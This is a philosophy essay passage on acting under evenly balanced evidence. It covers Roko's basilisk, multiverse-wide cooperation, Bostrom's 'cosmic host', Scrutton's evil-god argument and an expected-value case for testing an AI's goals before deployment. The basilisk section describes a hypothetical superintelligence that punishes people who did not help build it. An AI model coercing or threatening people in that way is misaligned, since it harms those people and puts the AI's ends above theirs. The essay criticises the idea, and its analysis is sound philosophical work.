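In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on the website LessWrong that people now call *Roko's basilisk*. A future superintelligence that wanted to do good might wish it had existed sooner, because it could then have helped more people. It might therefore punish anyone who had foreseen it and not helped to build it, because people who expected the punishment would help and the AI would arrive earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years, which made it famous.

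The argument resembles Pascal's wager with an AI in place of God. But another AI might reward people who refused to help and punish those who gave in. As with the two gods, this cancels the threat only if the two AIs are equally probable, and there are different reasons to doubt each. By the time the basilisk could punish anyone, it would already exist, so punishing them would not make it arrive sooner. An AI that wanted to do good would have a further reason not to torture people. The AI that rewards refusal might want to discourage blackmail, but it too would be rewarding conduct it could no longer change. It is hard to say which AI is less likely.

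A better reply, which doesn't need the opposite AI, is that a threat is only worth making to people who might give in to it. The formula (*p* − *q*)*V* leaves this out because it assumes that *p* is the same whatever we do. Suppose the probability that the AI threatens someone is 0.001 if they take such threats seriously and 0.00001 if they always ignore them. Ignoring threats then makes a person a hundred times less likely to face one. So the basilisk gives people a reason to help only if they are already disposed to give in to such threats.

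### Superintelligences that nobody will meet

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) considers cooperating with agents too far away to contact. The universe, or a collection of universes, may be large enough to contain many agents that make decisions much as we do but want different things. If so, our choosing to help them is evidence that they choose to help us. Suppose two such agents can each use their resources to gain 1 unit for themselves or 3 units for the other. If both help, each gets 3 instead of 1, although neither has sent a message. (Many philosophers reject the assumption that we should choose an act because it would be good *evidence* about what others do.)

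To help these agents, we need to know what they value, and a sceptic can say that every value has an opposite. Here *p* and *q* are the shares of the population that hold each of two opposite values. If 30 per cent of the agents want more of something, 20 per cent want less, and all care equally strongly, then providing more of it benefits them on balance. If the shares are equal, the benefits and harms cancel, but the agents may have other goals that nobody opposes.

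Oesterheld looks for evidence in how evolution shapes values and in the values of people who accept this sort of reasoning. Evolution favors some values over their opposites, since creatures that evolved in groups are more likely to love their children than to hate them. But our evidence comes from a single planet, and superintelligences that such creatures built might not share their makers' values.

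In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom suggests that powerful beings elsewhere may have preferences or agreements that amount to norms for everyone. This "cosmic host" could include distant superintelligences, gods, or the makers of a simulation we live in. He argues that we may have moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that respects these norms, and he recommends humility.

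We can easily make opposite guesses about what the host wants on a particular question, such as whether we should build a superintelligence this century, and we have almost no evidence to decide between them. It is easier to predict a norm against destroying what others have made, because beings with very different goals could all benefit from it. We could also build an AI that could learn the norms and adjust to them. That would be useful whichever guess was right, unless the host disliked obedience, as the perverse master does.

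### Can practical stakes break a tie?

Scrutton (2016), in *Why not believe in an evil God?*, grants that the evidence supports a good god and an evil god equally, but argues that belief in the good one is still more reasonable. She relies on *pragmatic encroachment*, the view that what is at stake can affect whether a belief is justified. In one of her examples, Mary remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. Her memory justifies believing that it will be open this Saturday if little depends on it, but no longer seems enough if her mother will have nothing to eat unless Mary transfers money in time.

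Scrutton cites research that links belief in a good god with coping better under stress, and belief in demons with greater distress. She infers that believing in an all-powerful evil god would probably be worse still. She thinks this makes belief in the good god more justified if the evidence is tied. She acknowledges that the effects vary between cultures. The Ju/'hoansi people of the Kalahari believed in spiteful gods, but anthropologists reported that they roared with laughter at stories about these gods and enjoyed the all-night dances where they chased the gods away with firebrands. The philosopher Roger White objected that Scrutton's argument might license wishful thinking, and she replied that wellbeing can only break ties, not outweigh evidence.

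In *Truth, consequences, and the Evil-god challenge*, Lancaster-Thomas (2018) argues that Scrutton's approach may undermine itself. In her thesis, she imagines identical twins, Sid and Sam, one of whom has committed a murder. The evidence against them is equally strong, but Sid doesn't mind dying and Sam badly wants to live. By Scrutton's reasoning, the jury should believe that Sid did it. That would be unjust, and a good god would presumably disapprove of injustice.

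She also thinks Scrutton misses the point of the strong form of the challenge. Suppose Susan says some tracks in a wood belong to a unicorn, and Steve replies that the evidence fits a werewolf equally well. It doesn't help Susan to reply that unicorns are nicer to believe in, because Steve wants her to give up both ideas. Scrutton's argument therefore bears only on the weak form, in which both gods are serious possibilities. Scrutton says she isn't arguing against belief in no god.

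Scrutton's main examples also don't support her conclusion. Mary needs better evidence because *being wrong* about the bank would be disastrous. The comfort of believing in a good god, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. Mary's case gives us a reason to check before we rely on something, but no reason to believe whatever makes us happiest.

### Caution at even odds

Decisions about AI are more like Mary's. Evidence that justifies trusting an AI to recommend films may not justify giving it control of an army, and we can say this without claiming that the AI is probably hostile. We can also be cautious without reaching a verdict like the jury's, just as a neighbour who knows only that one of the twins is a murderer can lock the door against both.

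At even odds, with a gain or loss of 100, the laboratory's two options are both worth 0, but testing the machine first can be worth more. Suppose a test would reveal the machine's goal, at a loss of 5 including the delay. The staff could run the test and switch the machine on only if it was a preserver. The expected value of this plan is 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45. The two goals are equally likely, so swapping their probabilities would not change this value.

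If the staff have only a range of credences, from 0.4 to 0.7, testing first is worth between 35 and 65. At every credence in that range, it still beats both switching the machine on at once and leaving it off, so all three of Greaves's rules recommend it.

This argument doesn't require hostile goals to be likely, but it fails if they are too unlikely. If the staff were 99 per cent sure that the machine was a preserver, testing first would be worth 94 and switching it on at once would be worth 98. The test also has to be informative. With these stakes, a test that a preserver passes 99 per cent of the time and a destroyer passes 95 per cent of the time is worth at most 2 units, which is less than the 5 units lost by testing.

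How much we would lose by waiting matters too. Testing first is the best plan for every credence from 0.4 to 0.7 only if waiting loses less than 30. The loss could be far greater if a careless rival would switch on its own machine in the meantime. People who favour delay often reply that it loses much less than a catastrophe would. If a friendly AI would bring a thousand years of equal benefits that would end on the same date whenever they began, a ten-year delay would lose 1 per cent of them, while extinction would lose them all. But the loss from delay would fall unevenly, since someone who died of a curable disease during those ten years would lose everything the AI could have given them.
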